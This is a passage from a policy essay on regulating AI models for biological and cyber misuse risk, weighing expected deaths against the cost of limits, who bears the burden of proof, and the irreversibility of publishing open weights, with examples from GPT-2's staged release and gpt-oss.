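Rare, extreme outcomes also dominate the average. Suppose that nine out of ten large outbreaks would kill 100,000 people each and the tenth would kill ten million. The average is 1.09 million deaths, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the one extreme outbreak. Researchers have the best chance of understanding typical outbreaks, which contribute very little to the average.

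This matters when weighing the danger against the cost of a limit. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, saving 200 lives a year is worth about $1.7 billion, and saving 20,000 about $170 billion. A limit that cost $10 billion a year in lost work and delayed research would not be worth it in the first case but would easily be worth it in the second. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the limit because they have different epidemics in mind.

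Whether ordinary intuitions about risk apply also depends on which harm is considered. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites some evidence that people do not worry seriously about a yearly risk of death of one in a million. Spread over eight billion people, a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 adds a risk of one in 20 million per person, which is well below that level. If the outbreak kills ten million, the added risk is one in 200,000, which is above it. That averages 40,000 deaths a year, but the deaths would come all at once, and a society that could easily absorb 40,000 extra deaths spread evenly through each year might not cope with ten million in one.

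If the size of the harm settles the matter, anyone can win the argument by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a model added a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that killed a billion people. A limit that halved that chance would save an expected 500 lives a year, more than the limit in the original example. But nobody can measure so small a chance of something that has never happened, and a critic could just as easily propose one in a billion.

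The other two inputs protect against this kind of argument, because either can reduce the result to zero, however large the catastrophe. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, there is no rise to prevent. If attackers can download an equally good model, the limit prevents none of the rise. It therefore makes sense to ask for evidence of the rise and of the limit's effect, both of which researchers can study with trials and tests, before debating how many people might die.

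In cyber security, a limit that keeps a model from attackers may slow down the people who repair software, so the calculation should also subtract the damage from flaws left open as a result. If the limit prevented $5 billion of damage a year from new attacks but left flaws open that led to $4 billion of other damage, its net benefit would be $1 billion a year.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Brooks's rule puts it on whoever wants a restriction. A precautionary rule puts it on the developer, who has to show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it. The two rules lead to the same decision when a model is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, but to opposite decisions in most disputed cases.

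Brooks's essay in AI Frontiers argues that risk depends on how confident people are in their estimates as well as on probability and harm. He notes that nobody would accept limits on groceries, electricity or the web without specific evidence of danger. He is right that a vague worry should not be enough to justify restrictions. But treating confidence as a separate factor can discount the same danger twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to raise the yearly risk by 0.4 points or not at all. Her estimate of the increase is 0.2 points, which already accounts for her doubt. Reducing it again because she is unsure would understate the danger. Uncertain estimates can also be too low, as they were when most experts thought AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030.

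A weakness of precautionary rules is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe. Regulators can withhold a harmless model indefinitely, without formally banning it, by continuing to ask for more evidence. They also tend to hear about attacks that used a model they allowed, but rarely learn when withholding a model has delayed a cure.

How much proof to demand should depend partly on whether the decision can be undone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause 10,000 extra deaths a year (a 0.4-point rise multiplied by Righetti's 2.5 million deaths). Suppose also that researchers need six months to find out whether it is dangerous. If the developer offers the model as a closed service and can add effective filters as soon as the results arrive, the expected toll from releasing it immediately is 10 per cent of 5,000,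 or 500 deaths. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot act on the results. If better defences then take five years to remove the danger, the expected toll is 10 per cent of 50,000, or 5,000 deaths, which is ten times as many even though the evidence is the same.

Brooks accepts that published weights may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that other people can still reduce the danger, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA. If somebody does this checking, it would shorten the five years in the example and help to justify publication.

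A second reply is that an equally capable model will soon be available anyway. If another developer would publish one four months later, the first developer is responsible for only four months of extra danger, and the expected deaths fall from 5,000 to about 330. This argument is strong for a developer whose model only matches what people can already download, but much weaker for one about to publish a new dangerous capability, because the rival expected to publish in four months may be relying on the same reasoning.

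OpenAI used a version of this reasoning when it released gpt-oss in 2025. According to Brooks, the company approved the release partly because the model was less capable than closed models, including its own GPT-5. But an attacker cannot remove the filters from GPT-5 and run it in private, so the best existing open-weight model is a better comparison.

Limits on closed models are easier to reverse, so imposing one briefly should require less evidence. But temporary rules often stay in place longer than intended, so these limits, like emergency orders, should expire on a fixed date. Anyone who wants to restrict a model would then need to show a plausible, measured danger at first and make a stronger case for each renewal.

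GPT-2's staged release shows how a developer can gather evidence before taking a step it cannot reverse. By August 2019, OpenAI had published a version about half the size of the full model. It planned to publish the full model within months, but said that misuse of the smaller version or a partner's findings could change the plan. Outsiders could test each smaller version while the full model's weights were still private. A developer could do the same today by offering a new model as a closed service for a few months before publishing the weights.

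That burden is fair only if the developer knows in advance what counts as passing. It might have to show, for example, that its model gives trained biologists no significant advantage over the best model they can already download. A government that refuses to name such a test, or keeps changing it, has in effect banned publication and should have to defend the ban openly.
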